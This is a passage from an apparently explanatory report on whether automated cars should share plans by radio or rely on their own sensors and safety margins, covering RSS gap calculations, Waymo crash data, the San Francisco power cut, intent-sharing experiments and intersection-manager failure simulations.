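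The first three terms add up to the distance the follower covers before it stops, and the last term is the leader's stopping distance. The gap has to be at least the difference between them.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The follower takes 0.5 seconds to respond, might accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The leader may brake at up to 8 m/s². Before it responds, the follower covers 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 55.1 m to stop, for a total of about 65 m. The leader stops in 25 m. The safe gap is therefore about 40 m, or two seconds of travel at 20 m/s.

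Now suppose the leader broadcasts that it will never brake harder than 4 m/s², and the follower relies on this. The leader would then need at least 50 m to stop, so the safe gap falls to about 15 m. If cars are 5 m long, a lane at this speed can carry about 3,500 cars an hour with the shorter gap, compared with about 1,600 with the longer one.

Trusting the leader's promise lets the follower drive 25 m closer, but the follower needs those 25 m if the leader breaks the promise. A leader braking at 8 m/s² stops in 25 m less than the follower allowed for, and a leader that meets a child in the road should brake that hard whatever it has promised. A better radio link would not change this, because the saving comes entirely from the follower being less prepared for hard braking.

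A company can also shorten gaps without trusting another car. If its own car is sure to brake at 8 m/s² instead of 4, the gap it needs behind a leader that has made no promise falls to about 13 m, even less than with the promise. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors expect automated cars to brake better than typical human drivers, although no car could count on 8 m/s² on a wet or icy road. Responding faster helps less. Even a follower that responded instantly would need 25 m if it braked at 4 m/s², half as hard as the leader.

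The 40 m gap also rests on an assumption about the leader's brakes, since the follower cannot know what they can do. If the leader could stop dead, as it nearly would on hitting a parked lorry, the gap would have to be 65 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that following every car as if it were standing still would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and they want regulators to set the assumed values. RSS and trajectory sharing both depend on expectations about other vehicles, but RSS applies its limits to every car, while a broadcast promise covers one car and holds only as long as that car keeps it.

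A gap can also become unsafe through no fault of the follower, for instance when another car pulls in ahead. Under RSS, the follower may then accelerate by no more than a for ρ seconds, after which it must brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it is already stationary, it must stay so. The researchers prove by induction, from one safe moment to the next, that a car obeying these rules never hits the car in front, as long as that car does not reverse or brake harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed this result with KeYmaera X, a program that checks mathematical proofs about moving systems.

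The calculation also doesn't require cars to agree on a joint plan. Each car works out a separate acceleration limit for each neighbour and obeys the strictest one.

However, a rule that prevents collisions can still leave cars stuck. RSS has a similar formula for cars that approach head-on. On the one-lane street described earlier, with both cars at 5 m/s and the same response, acceleration and braking values as above, each would have to start responding when they were 14.5 m apart. They would stop without touching, but the formula does not determine which of them should reverse.

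### The safety record

Waymo's crash figures are the best evidence on cars that rely on their own sensors, though these cars may not keep exactly the distances in Mobileye's formula. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published an independent comparison, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. It reported that driverless Waymos had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas.

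Robotaxi and human crash rates are hard to compare because robotaxi companies had to report even scrapes to the federal government, while human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. In *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the IIHS figures, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 736 robotaxi crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. For Waymos without a driver, that left 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. At the human rate of 4.06 per million miles, there would have been about 200 crashes over the same distance.

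The rear-end crashes are the most direct evidence on following distance. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymos hit the car in front twice, compared with about 22 times expected at the human rate. Other vehicles rear-ended a Waymo 13 times, also compared with about 22 expected, but that difference could be due to chance. A car that keeps its own distance has much more control over the gap ahead than the gap behind.

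The largest group of remaining crashes, 23 of the 64, happened at an angle, typically where paths cross. The Berkeley researchers expect connections to help most in these cases. Teoh and colleagues judged the Waymo to be the main contributor, or possibly so, in only 10 of the 64 crashes. In most of the others, somebody else made the error, usually a human driver. A radio warning of that driver's position might have helped, but sharing plans between robotaxis would have done little.

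The figures exclude motorways, where Waymo did not yet drive without a human. Waymo's advantage varied from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, and Austin had too few crashes to compare. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes, so the two groups may well have been driving on different kinds of road. Teoh and colleagues caution that a lower crash rate does not by itself make a car "safe", since the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

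Waymo's own, larger analysis (Waymo, 2026) covers 220 million driverless miles to the end of March 2026. It found 94 per cent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had, and 82 per cent fewer causing any injury. Together, the two analyses are good evidence that a car can be much safer than the average driver without receiving other vehicles' plans. They cannot show whether exchanging plans would reduce crashes further, because neither compares Waymos with robotaxis that exchange them. Crash rates also do not measure time lost in standoffs.

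### The San Francisco power cut

A substation fire on 20 December 2025 cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymos treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, which requires no messages, and according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But cars that asked for confirmation had to wait for an answer, and a backlog of requests left them stopped at dark junctions.

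In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service, Waymo (2026) said that the first signals failed at around noon and that its cars coped for several hours. Requests for confirmation began to far exceed their usual number at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymos drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. That total includes stops in ordinary congestion as well as any caused by the backlog. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. But Fortune (2025) described Waymos stopped in the middle of junctions, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. Wang (2026) reported in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* that a supervisor showed video of fire engines and buses stuck behind stopped Waymos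 at a city hearing the following March.

Supporters of both positions can cite this case. The cars had a rule that worked without messages, and the trouble came when they waited for a message anyway. Cars that had to wait for a broadcast or a reservation would have the same weakness. If the power failed at a junction run by an intersection manager, the rule that no car enters without a confirmation would keep every car out, unless the designers had given the cars another way to cross. On the other hand, Chinmay Jain, who directs Waymo's work on driving behaviour, told the hearing that the cars' caution was part of the problem, according to The Voice of San Francisco. One car that stops when unsure is a nuisance, but when hundreds stop on the same evening because of the same uncertainty, they block traffic across the city.

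Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need to govern how companies use remote workers. Smith focused on the minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip. Smith wants the definition to include a minimum standard that a car would fail if it simply paused in a live lane where a human driver would not. Such a car would arguably not belong to Level 4, the class of vehicles that need no human to take over.

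### Messages in addition to distance

A third position, between the other two, is that messages are useful but should not replace a safety margin. The car calculates its distances as if it had received no messages. It may then respond to a message by slowing down earlier, leaving more room or choosing a different route, but it must not drive closer to another vehicle than its own sensors and brakes justify.

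In the car-following example, the car would keep its 40 m gap even after the leader's promise, but a broadcast that the leader was braking could still help. If the message cut the car's response time from 0.5 to 0.2 seconds, it would need only 31 m to stop safely, leaving 9 m to spare. If the message were lost, the car would no longer have the extra 9 m but would keep its original margin. A false message would make it brake unnecessarily, which wastes time and can startle the driver behind, but is usually less dangerous than following too closely.

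Shared plans keep much of their benefit under this restriction. Cars can still use messages to agree which goes first in the one-lane street, and a car on a slip road can ask for a gap and move into it once its sensors detect it. Under the third position, vehicles lose the space they would save by following at 15 m or by crossing a junction on reserved tiles with centimetres of clearance.

Waymo's practice is close to this. Its *Fleet response* (2024) describes remote workers who supply information about a situation, but the car does not rely solely on that information. After the power cut, the company built a system that marks a blacked-out region for the whole fleet. Cars that receive this message hesitate less because they ask for fewer confirmations, but they still treat a junction with a dark signal as a four-way stop and watch the traffic themselves. The message changes how they interpret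 the signal but not the distances they keep. The power cut also suggests adding to the rule that a car should not simply stop where it is when a message fails to arrive.

Maintenance is the weak point of V2V. In a comment under Templeton's post, Dan Lyke observed that anything built on V2V has to work without it, so nobody will notice when a radio fails. Drivers soon notice a broken traffic light, but a car with a broken transmitter drives much as before. Owners would have to test the radios regularly or accept that some unknown share of the cars around them had stopped sending messages.

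## Whether a broadcast plan is better than a prediction

A broadcast plan is useful only if it predicts the car's motion more accurately than its neighbours would have without it. The simplest forecast is that a car will keep its present speed. For the cooperating car in the merging example, which brakes at 2 m/s² for one second and then holds its new speed, that forecast is wrong by 3 m after two seconds and, as calculated earlier, by 9 m after five. A broadcast plan would have had no error if the car had followed it.

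A constant-acceleration forecast can be even less accurate. If the neighbour's software assumes that the measured braking will continue, it predicts that the car will fall 25 m behind its constant-speed position in five seconds, which is 16 m too far back. Once the car has settled at its new speed, a constant-speed forecast is correct again, so the plan helps only around changes of speed or direction. Its value in traffic depends on how often cars make such changes and how many of them a good forecast would have anticipated.

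### Lane changes on a simulated motorway

In their 2025 study, Molina-Masegosa and colleagues simulated a 5 km motorway with three lanes in each direction and 15 or 25 vehicles per kilometre in each lane. Four-fifths of the vehicles were cars with a preferred speed of about 120 km/h, and the rest were lorries with a preferred speed of about 80 km/h. A car's software requested help with a lane change if it predicted that the move would benefit the car within five seconds, that a vehicle in the next lane was in the way, and that the move would be safe if that vehicle braked as in the calculation above. If the traffic then did not develop as predicted, the car usually had to abandon the lane change.

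The researchers ran the simulation with two kinds of forecast. One assumed that the nearest vehicles would keep their current speeds. The other represented intent sharing by giving the software nearly exact knowledge of where the surrounding vehicles would go.

| Vehicles per km per lane | Forecast | Completed lane changes per vehicle per hour | Failed attempts per vehicle per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
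| 15 | Constant speed | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| 15 | Intent sharing | 4.4 | 0.7 |
| 25 | Constant speed | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| 25 | Intent sharing | 6.2 | 1.6 |

According to the study, the success rate rose from 57 to 85 per cent in lighter traffic and from 41 to 79 per cent in denser traffic. The 41 per cent figure does not match the counts in the table, which give about 50 per cent, so the gain in dense traffic may be nearer 30 percentage points than 38. With a stationary vehicle blocking the right-hand lane, the rates rose from 55 to 85 per cent and from 47 to 79 per cent.

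Most of the improvement came from cars making fewer requests. In the lighter traffic, attempts fell from 7.2 to 5.1 per vehicle per hour, while completed lane changes rose only from 4.1 to 4.4. Avoiding requests that would fail still helps, because nearly all the failures happened after the other vehicle had agreed to slow down, and unnecessary braking delays both that vehicle and the traffic behind it. A failure in this study means that a car did not complete its planned lane change, and the study did not measure crashes.

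The study's design also favours intent sharing. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues compared it with a very simple forecast, although they report that a constant-acceleration forecast gave similar results. In the intent-sharing runs, the software calculated the paths of all vehicles up to 500 m ahead with the same formulas that the simulator used to move them. A real plan would be less accurate because the sending car must also predict the vehicles in front of it. The results are therefore close to an upper limit on what sharing plans could achieve.

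They also measure the value of an accurate forecast, whatever its source. A predictor that had learned the simulator's formulas would have done just as well without a radio. Human drivers do not follow such formulas, so no predictor could forecast them as exactly, but they also have no computed plans to broadcast.

### Merging in front of an approaching car

A car can also broadcast limits on its motion instead of one exact path. *Evaluating Intent Sharing Communication using Real Connected Vehicles* (Wang, Avedisov et al., 2023) gives the example of a car that, for the next five seconds, will stay in its lane, drive at 22 to 25 m/s, and neither brake nor accelerate at more than 1 m/s². Such a message takes 51 bytes. Encoding the same information as a series of road segments that the car would occupy at stated times took 431 to 1,231 bytes, depending on the length of the time steps.

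Both kinds of message were tested on two highways in Michigan. One car sent its intent ten times a second as it drove, while a second car, parked nearby, recorded which messages arrived. On the rural US-23, reception was good up to about 200 m and then declined gradually, though some messages arrived from a kilometre away. On the urban I-275, with more traffic, buildings and bridges in the way, it declined sooner and more steeply. Large messages were lost more often than small ones on both roads. Only one car sent intent messages, so the tests could not measure what happens when a hundred cars do so at once.

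Wang and colleagues then calculated the benefit in a simulated merge. A stopped car waits beside a main road while another approaches. The waiting car's software calculates T₀, the time when the waiting car would have cleared the point where their paths meet, and T₁, the earliest time the approaching car could reach that point. The waiting car can safely go first only if T₀ is less than T₁.

Without a statement of intent, the waiting car's software has to assume that the approaching car will accelerate as hard as it can. Suppose the approaching car is 100 m away, travelling at 13.4 m/s, and could accelerate at 3 m/s² to a top speed of 20 m/s. It could arrive in 5.4 seconds. If it has broadcast that it will stay within about 0.4 m/s of its present speed, it cannot arrive in less than about 7 seconds. The waiting car gains almost two seconds in which it can safely go first.

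In the simulation, this benefit was almost the same when only 40 per cent of the intent messages arrived as when all of them did, but it fell sharply at lower rates. Each message covered ten seconds, so a car needed only an occasional one. At 40 per cent delivery, the chance of losing ten in a row, one second's worth, is about 0.6 per cent. This assumes, as Wang and colleagues did, that each message arrives or fails independently. On a real road, a bridge or a lorry can block every message for several seconds, so the tolerance for lost messages is probably lower.

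The same group later tested the method with human drivers on a closed track (Wang, Avedisov and colleagues, 2024, *Intent Sharing in Cooperative Maneuvering*). A computer in the waiting car beeped when the driver could no longer be sure of merging ahead safely. When the approaching car held a steady 48 km/h, the beep came 3.4 seconds into the test. Without the intent messages, it would have come at 2.7 seconds. When the approaching car was slowing down, the messages delayed the beep from 2.8 to 5.0 seconds. Position and speed alone hardly distinguished the two cases, because the approaching car began at a similar speed in both. Drivers who set off before the beep always merged without a conflict.

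The vehicles and messages here are real, but the baseline is again weak, because software that must guarantee safety has to allow for the worst case. A robotaxi that plans with probabilities would not expect every approaching car to accelerate at full power, so it would gain less from the message, though it would also have no safety guarantee. Intent messages help most when a cautious car would otherwise wait for a very long gap, like the merging car in the Berkeley analysis.

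Wang and colleagues also simulated a merge onto another Michigan highway, M-14, to test how far ahead a plan should extend. The warning time was 3.1 seconds without intent messages, 4.3 seconds when the messages covered the next five seconds, and 5.2 seconds when they covered ten. Covering fifteen seconds increased it further, but by less, and twenty seconds covered the whole manoeuvre. The researchers took the approaching car's intent from the later part of its own recorded drive, and they acknowledge that no real car could know its future so accurately.

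### Late messages

A plan can remain useful for as long as it runs, whereas a position message quickly goes out of date. Gupta, Ard and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Degradation Attacks in Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Intention Sharing*, tested this with a real car on a 230 m track. The car followed a simulated leader and received the leader's messages through real radios. The researchers first flooded the roadside radio unit with junk data to measure the delays an attacker could cause, then imposed delays of up to two seconds while the leader accelerated and braked according to a standard driving cycle. They ran 13 scenarios with one follower and 13 with a simulated third car behind the real one.

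They compared three versions of the software that controlled the following car:

- The status-only version received the leader's position, speed and acceleration, and assumed that the acceleration would continue.
- The plan-based version used the leader's broadcast plan as if it had just been sent.
- The delay-aware version also used the plan, but first corrected it for the delay.

The status-only version crashed in seven trials in each configuration, all at delays of about one second or more. The two versions that used the plan never crashed. The leader was simulated, so a crash here means that the gap to it became too small, and no car was damaged. Under attack, the status-only car's error in matching the leader's speed rose by as much as 93 per cent, compared with at most 5 per cent for the other two.

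The leader's plan had 32 points, half a second apart, covering 16 seconds. If the message arrives two seconds late, the delay-aware software skips the first four points and still has 14 seconds of plan left. Suppose a leader travelling at 10 m/s sends a message one second before it starts braking at 3 m/s². When the message arrives two seconds later, the leader has slowed to 7 m/s. The plan includes this braking, but a status message sent at the same time would only describe a car travelling steadily at 10 m/s. Gupta and colleagues write that sharing plans "converts communication freshness requirements into prediction-accuracy requirements".

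If the delay is so long that the plan runs out, the delay-aware software treats the leader as stopped at its last planned position, so the following car sometimes had to accelerate and brake much harder than it did without an attack. The simpler plan-based version was smoother and also avoided every collision, although it treated a two-second-old plan as current. Knowing roughly how the leader will brake may therefore matter more than knowing exactly when.

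The researchers say that collisions remain possible if messages stop altogether, if the delay is longer than the plan, if the stated intentions are inaccurate or if the leader makes an emergency manoeuvre. They leave lane changes and junctions to future work. These exclusions matter because the simulated leader followed a set driving cycle and never had to abandon its plan. If a real leader at 15 m/s broadcasts a plan to keep its speed and then brakes at 8 m/s² for a child, it stops in 1.9 seconds, after 14 m. If its new plan takes two seconds to arrive, a follower relying on the old one will have travelled 30 m, and will have hit the leader unless it started more than 16 m behind.

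A real follower would also have its own sensors, but in the experiment the car's lidar had no physical leader to detect, so the radio was its only source of information about the leader. The results are good evidence that a car controlled by radio copes better with late plans than with late positions. They don't show whether such a car would do better than one that watches the leader's brake lights.

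### Clocks, positions and channel space

All of these results assume that cars agree on the time. A plan gives a car's position at each moment, so if two clocks differ by a tenth of a second, a car travelling at 120 km/h appears 3.3 m from its true position. Gupta and colleagues synchronised every device to GPS time. GPS clocks are easily accurate enough, but a car that loses the signal in a tunnel has to rely on its own clock until the signal returns.

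Errors in position, which can put a broadcast manoeuvre in the wrong lane, are harder to avoid. The car in Gupta and colleagues' experiment used a corrected form of GPS that can be accurate to a few centimetres, but most cars do not have it. *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* (2026) treats position error as a further source of uncertainty in any information received by radio. If the receiving car's sensors can detect the sender, its software can compare the detected position with the broadcast one and shift the whole plan by the difference. It cannot do this when the sender is hidden behind a lorry, which is when the broadcast would be most useful.

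The radio channel also has limited capacity. Each plan in Gupta and colleagues' experiment was 272 bytes, and the leader sent 20 a second, or about 44 kilobits per second. This is negligible for one car, but at the higher density in the lane-change study, about 150 vehicles would be within range of a radio that reaches 500 m. If all of them sent plans at this rate, they would need 6.5 megabits per second. The Wi-Fi-based radios commonly transmit at only 6 megabits per second, and the cars' ordinary position messages need capacity as well. If each car sent one plan a second, the total would fall to about 0.3 megabits per second.

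For this reason, the cars in Molina-Masegosa and colleagues' simulations send a new plan only when the old one has changed significantly or is a second old. This saves channel space but allows some error. If only changes of 1.5 m or more count as significant, for example, a neighbour's expectation can be wrong by up to 1.5 m even when every message arrives. A lower threshold reduces this error but puts more messages on the channel, and more are lost when it is crowded.

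Wang and colleagues suggest sending longer plans less often when reception is good. Longer plans also allow more cooperation. In their 2026 simulations, Molina-Masegosa and colleagues let a car ask for help from vehicles further back in the lane it wanted to join, not just the nearest one. Between 20 and 30 per cent of requests went to the second vehicle back, but only about 0.5 per cent to the third. With five-second plans, a gap opened that far back usually could not reach the car in time.

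### Plans that change after sending

A plan can become outdated even if every message arrives. Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, in *Towards effective V2X maneuver coordinations* (2024), counted the reasons simulated lane changes failed. The cars exchanged five-second plans. Lost messages caused fewer than one request in a thousand to fail, but the success rate still fell from 62 per cent at 10 vehicles per kilometre per lane to 27 per cent at 25.

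At the higher density, most requests failed, and better radios would have prevented almost none of these failures. About a quarter of the requests failed during negotiation, nearly always because the other vehicle was already cooperating with a third. Another 48 per cent failed after both vehicles had agreed, usually because the traffic changed and the car could not move over in time. When vehicles ahead braked or changed lanes, every car behind them had to revise its plan.

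Cars also drift from their plans even when the plans haven't changed. *Robust Real-Time Coordination of CAVs* (2025) simulated two cars crossing a junction and carrying out their planned controls without replanning. With two existing methods that planned only a single intended path, the range of each car's possible positions stayed wide throughout the crossing, although nothing had failed. Small random disturbances add up until the next update. *A Robust Cooperative Vehicle Coordination Framework for Intersection Crossing* (2025) therefore treats the timing of updates and the choice of path as one problem, because a path's safety depends on the information the other cars have about it.

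The last few seconds of a 16-second plan are much less reliable than the first few. A receiver needs to estimate how wrong the plan may be at each moment, which it can do from the limits on speed and acceleration that Wang and colleagues broadcast, but not from a list of exact positions.

### Comparison with learned predictors

None of these experiments compared a broadcast plan with a trained predictor of the kind that robotaxis use. *Real-world implementation of maneuver coordination service for unsignalized intersections* (2025) found in a test-track trial that coordination messages shortened the time needed to cross a junction without traffic lights, but its baseline was vehicles that did not cooperate.

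A more direct comparison comes from drones. Zhu, Martinez Claramunt and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Interaction-Aware Trajectory Predictions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments*, simulated six small drones that had to exchange places in the air. Each drone's software planned one second ahead and needed to know where the others would go. In one version, the drones shared their plans. In another, a neural network predicted the others' movements from the past second of flight, and in a third the software assumed that they would keep their present velocity. The researchers also tested an older method that makes no forecast and keeps each drone inside its own cell of space. In the hardest of the four scenarios, they obtained these results:

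| Information about the other drones | Runs with a collision, out of 50 | Average time in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Shared plans | 0 | 5.2 s |
| Learned forecast | 3 | 5.5 s |
| Constant-velocity forecast | 15 | 6.0 s |
| No forecast, separate cells | 0 | 11.3 s |

The learned forecast needed no messages and eliminated four-fifths of the collisions that occurred with the constant-velocity forecast. It had no collisions in the three easier scenarios. If cars behaved similarly, a good predictor would provide much of the benefit that Molina-Masegosa and colleagues attribute to sharing plans. The method with no forecast was as safe as shared plans but took more than twice as long. A car that relies on distance alone also gives up time for safety.

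The remaining three collisions are not a clean measure of what sharing plans adds. The drones that shared plans also planned one after another, each working around the others, so their perfect record partly reflects that coordination. On the other hand, the neural network had an easy task, because it had exact positions for every drone and was trained on flights by the same planning software it had to predict.

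When Zhu and colleagues replaced some of the six drones with ones that used the cell method, the learned forecasts became less reliable. There were no collisions with one such drone, two in 50 runs with two, and four with three. A robotaxi company could face a similar problem if it trained its predictor mainly on human drivers and its own cars, and then met a competitor's cars. A broadcast plan avoids this problem because the receiver does not need to learn how the sender's software works.

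For cars, the usual test scores also don't show whether a broadcast plan is better than a prediction. In a standard test based on Waymo's recorded drives, used in *Enhanced Motion Forecasting with Plug-and-Play Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), a model receives one second of a vehicle's past motion and predicts the next eight seconds. Models make several guesses, and researchers score the closest. *Efficient Virtuoso* (2025), for example, uses 20 guesses and counts a miss only if all of them end more than 2 m from the vehicle's true final position. This scoring rewards a model for having one accurate guess among several, but a car on the road has to act before it knows which guess is right.

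When a robotaxi approaches a car waiting at a side road, a model that predicts both "it will wait" and "it will pull out" scores almost perfectly whichever happens, but the robotaxi still has to prepare for both. A broadcast plan would show which to expect. Predictors can sometimes infer this from small cues. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a slight deceleration indicating that a car will yield. But a car that will turn off in four seconds because its passenger has asked to stop may not yet have done anything a predictor could detect.

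Vehicles can also combine broadcast plans with prediction. According to the survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a model forecasts other road users more accurately when it receives the true future path of its own car. A neighbour's broadcast plan could probably help in the same way. If a robotaxi's software knows that the car ahead is about to stop, it can better predict what the human driver behind that car will do. To save bandwidth, robots in *With Whom to Communicate* (2020) learn to request another robot's plan only when they need it, and otherwise predict its path from its current state.

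Cars could also use the channel to share what their sensors detect. Li, Que and colleagues (2026), in *CoSel*, gave a trained predictor observations from other cars and roadside units and left the car's planning software unchanged. On a simulated driving benchmark, their system scored 70.7, which was 7.5 points more than the best cooperative system they compared it with. When the car's own sensors missed objects, their system's collisions rose from 17 to 19 in 72 scenarios, while those of an existing cooperative system rose from 19 to 32.

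The gain can also be very small. In *Collaborative Trajectory Prediction via Late Fusion*, Abdel Madjid, Mebrahtu and colleagues (2026) had cars exchange their forecasts of other road users. On recordings from two real cars, the share of forecasts that ended within half a metre of the true position improved by 1.7 per cent for one car and 1.2 per cent for the other. Shared observations and forecasts can cover pedestrians and human drivers, which a car's own plan cannot. But they do not include the path that the sender's software has chosen, which only the sender has.

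## Mechanical failure at an intersection run by reservations

A broadcast plan is useful only while the car can carry it out. This matters most at a junction run by reservations, where the intersection manager schedules cars to pass very close together. Dresner and Stone (2008), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Failure at Intersections of Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a car that suddenly could not keep to its schedule. They concluded that their reservation system was unsuitable for use without extra safeguards.

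### One stopped car

Dresner and Stone published results for two junctions, one with three lanes in each direction and one with six. Five cars a second arrived at the smaller junction and ten a second at the larger one, which is about 1,500 an hour in each approach lane at both. This was close to the most the manager could handle, because they wanted the junction full when the failure happened.

To start an incident, the researchers picked a random point inside the intersection and drew two perpendicular lines through that point. The first car to cross either line stopped instantly and stayed there. Any car that touched a stopped car also stopped instantly. They let the simulation run for another 60 seconds, counted the crashed cars and averaged the counts over many runs.

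On average, 27.9 cars crashed at the three-lane junction and 90.9 at the six-lane one. The smaller junction filled up within about 50 seconds. At the larger one, the pile-up did not slow until more than 70 cars had crashed, and cars were still hitting it after a minute.

This happened partly because the cars' software ignores other cars that it detects at such an intersection, including a wrecked one, since near misses are normal there.

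The manager also had no information about the wreck. Its reservation table contains the cars' plans, which do not change when a car breaks down. After the stopped car's scheduled departure, the table showed its tiles as free, so the manager granted them to the next car, which hit the wreck and blocked more tiles.

Dresner and Stone repeated the experiment with human drivers in 5 per cent of the cars. The manager also ran traffic lights and kept automated cars off any path whose light was green, yellow or only recently red. The pile-ups were smaller, at 19.3 and 49.3 cars. Dresner and Stone attribute this to the wider margins that human drivers need and to the fact that these drivers do not enter the intersection blindly. But these runs had only a third of the traffic, which would probably have made the pile-ups smaller anyway.

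### Stopping entries and sounding an alarm

Under the proposed remedy, the manager refuses all further requests as soon as it learns of an incident. It can't reliably withdraw reservations it has already granted, because the message might get lost and a car has no incentive to acknowledge it. So the manager also broadcasts an alarm repeatedly. A car that receives the alarm before entering stops if it still can, even if it holds a reservation. A car already inside starts responding to its sensors again and brakes if it is about to hit something.

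Dresner and Stone first considered making every car stop at once. They decided against it because cars that would have cleared the junction safely would instead stop inside it and become obstacles. This would be especially harmful if the first wreck was at the edge, where few cars would have hit it.

The table gives the average number of crashed cars per incident, including the one that the researchers stopped.

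| Safeguards | Automated only, 3 lanes | Automated only, 6 lanes | 5% human drivers, 3 lanes | 5% human drivers, 6 lanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 90.9 | 19.3 | 49.3 |
| Manager stops granting reservations, no car receives the alarm | 2.63 | 3.23 | 2.23 | 2.35 |
| As above, 60% of cars receive the alarm | 1.89 | 2.69 | 1.72 | 1.98 |
| As above, all cars receive the alarm | 1.36 | 1.77 | 1.22 | 1.50 |

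Most of the improvement comes from refusing new reservations, which needs no new message. A car without a reservation does not enter, so only cars that already hold one can still hit the wreck. The alarm helps those cars, cutting further crashes at the six-lane junction with only automated cars from 2.23 to 0.77 per incident. In *Autonomous Intersection Management*, a doctoral dissertation that extends these experiments, Dresner (2009) reports that when all cars received the alarm, 75 per cent of incidents at the three-lane junction and 60 per cent at the six-lane one involved only the car that had been stopped on purpose.

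Crash counts don't reflect severity, so Dresner and Stone also added up the squares of the speeds at which cars crashed. The energy of an impact grows with the square of speed, so two cars crashing at 20 m/s add 800 to the total, while thirty cars crashing at 2 m/s add 120. At the six-lane junction, refusing reservations cut this total by a factor of more than 25, and the alarm halved what remained. The alarm helped mainly in the first three seconds. Without it, the total grew exactly as it did with no safeguards, until the first cars without reservations stopped short of the junction.

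### Would crashes fall by over 80 per cent?

Dresner and Stone conclude that automated cars and an intersection like theirs would cut collisions in intersections by over 80 per cent. They start from a 2002 report for the US Federal Highway Administration, which attributed more than 95 per cent of accidents to driver error and most of the rest to vehicle failures and problems with roads. They assume that automation removes driver error and that each accident today involves only one car.

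Out of 100 accidents today, five would remain. In the worst case with safeguards, each would involve 3.23 cars, so about 16 cars would crash instead of 100, a fall of 84 per cent. Slightly fewer cars would crash than today even if accidents fell by only about 70 per cent, since 30 accidents with 3.23 cars each make 97 crashed cars.

The one-car assumption works against their own conclusion. If accidents today involve two cars on average, the fall is 92 per cent. The other assumptions are easier to test with a small formula. Let N be the average number of cars in an incident, and let s be the rate of accidents from new causes, such as software faults, as a share of all accidents today. The number of crashed cars, as a share of today's number, is then

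R = N × (0.05 + s).

Dresner and Stone's estimate uses N = 3.23 and s = 0. Without safeguards, N rises to 90.9 at the six-lane intersection and R to about 4.5, so more than four times as many cars would crash as today, even with no driver errors. At the three-lane intersection, 1.4 times as many would crash.

In the main experiment, the manager detects the failure the moment it happens. Dresner later delayed its response by one, three and five seconds, and found that each second did about as much harm as 20 per cent of cars not receiving the alarm. At the six-lane junction, that is about 0.3 more crashed cars for each second of delay. The two effects add up, so if the manager responded five seconds late and no car received the alarm, N would be about 4.7 and the fall would be about 76 per cent. The estimate holds up fairly well for delays of this size, but not for long ones. Without safeguards,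 the six-lane pile-up grew by about 1.5 cars a second, so a failure that went unnoticed for roughly 13 seconds would bring N to 20, at which point the benefit disappears.

**No software faults.** Dresner and Stone list errors in the driving software among the possible causes of a collision, but their estimate allows for none. This omission matters much more than a few seconds' delay. With N = 3.23, the fall stays above 80 per cent only if s is below about 0.012, meaning that new kinds of fault cause accidents at little more than 1 per cent of today's total rate. The insurers' study of Waymo described earlier gives a rough idea of a real value. It found 10 crashes in which the robotaxi was, or may have been, the main contributor, over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 200. Setting s to that ratio, 0.05, reduces the fall to 68 per cent, which would still be a large improvement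 but is well short of the claim. The manager's own software could also fail, for example by giving one tile to two cars, and then more than one car might be in the wrong place.

**No human drivers.** If 5 per cent of drivers are human and make mistakes at today's rate, they add about 0.0475 to s. With the corresponding six-lane figure of 2.35 cars per incident, the fall is then about 77 per cent, provided that incidents started by human drivers are no bigger than the simulated ones.

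The only fault simulated was a sudden stop. No ordinary breakdown stops a car dead, so the cars behind the simulated wreck had less time to respond than they would have in reality. But a stopped car stays in one place, whereas a car with a stuck accelerator or jammed steering crosses tiles that the manager has granted to others, and one with failed brakes may enter without any reservation. Refusing new requests doesn't stop such a car, and the cars it threatens already hold reservations. Dresner and Stone leave all of these faults to later work and say that a full analysis must cover many more hazards. Until someone simulates them, the figure of 3.23 is a worst case only for stopped cars.

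The estimate also takes the 5 per cent share for vehicle and road problems from human driving, where wide gaps keep most breakdowns from becoming collisions. Whatever the failure rate, a smaller fault would be enough to cause a crash at a junction with very narrow gaps.

### How the manager finds out

A manager can learn of a failure from the car itself or by observing it. Dresner and Stone suggest a device like an airbag sensor that sends a distress signal after a crash, as some aircraft equipment does. It would be fast, but a car that loses power and rolls to a halt without crashing would not trigger it. Cameras at the junction could detect a car that was out of place, though Dresner and Stone expect them to be slower. The manager could also detect that a car had not sent the message reporting a completed crossing, but that message is optional, and the manager could detect its absence only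 after the car was due to leave.

In *R2IM*, a 2020 paper from Arizona State University, Khayatian, Dedinsky and colleagues describe a manager that compares each car's observed position with its expected one and declares an emergency when the difference exceeds a set limit. They call a car that exceeds this limit a "rogue vehicle", whatever the cause.

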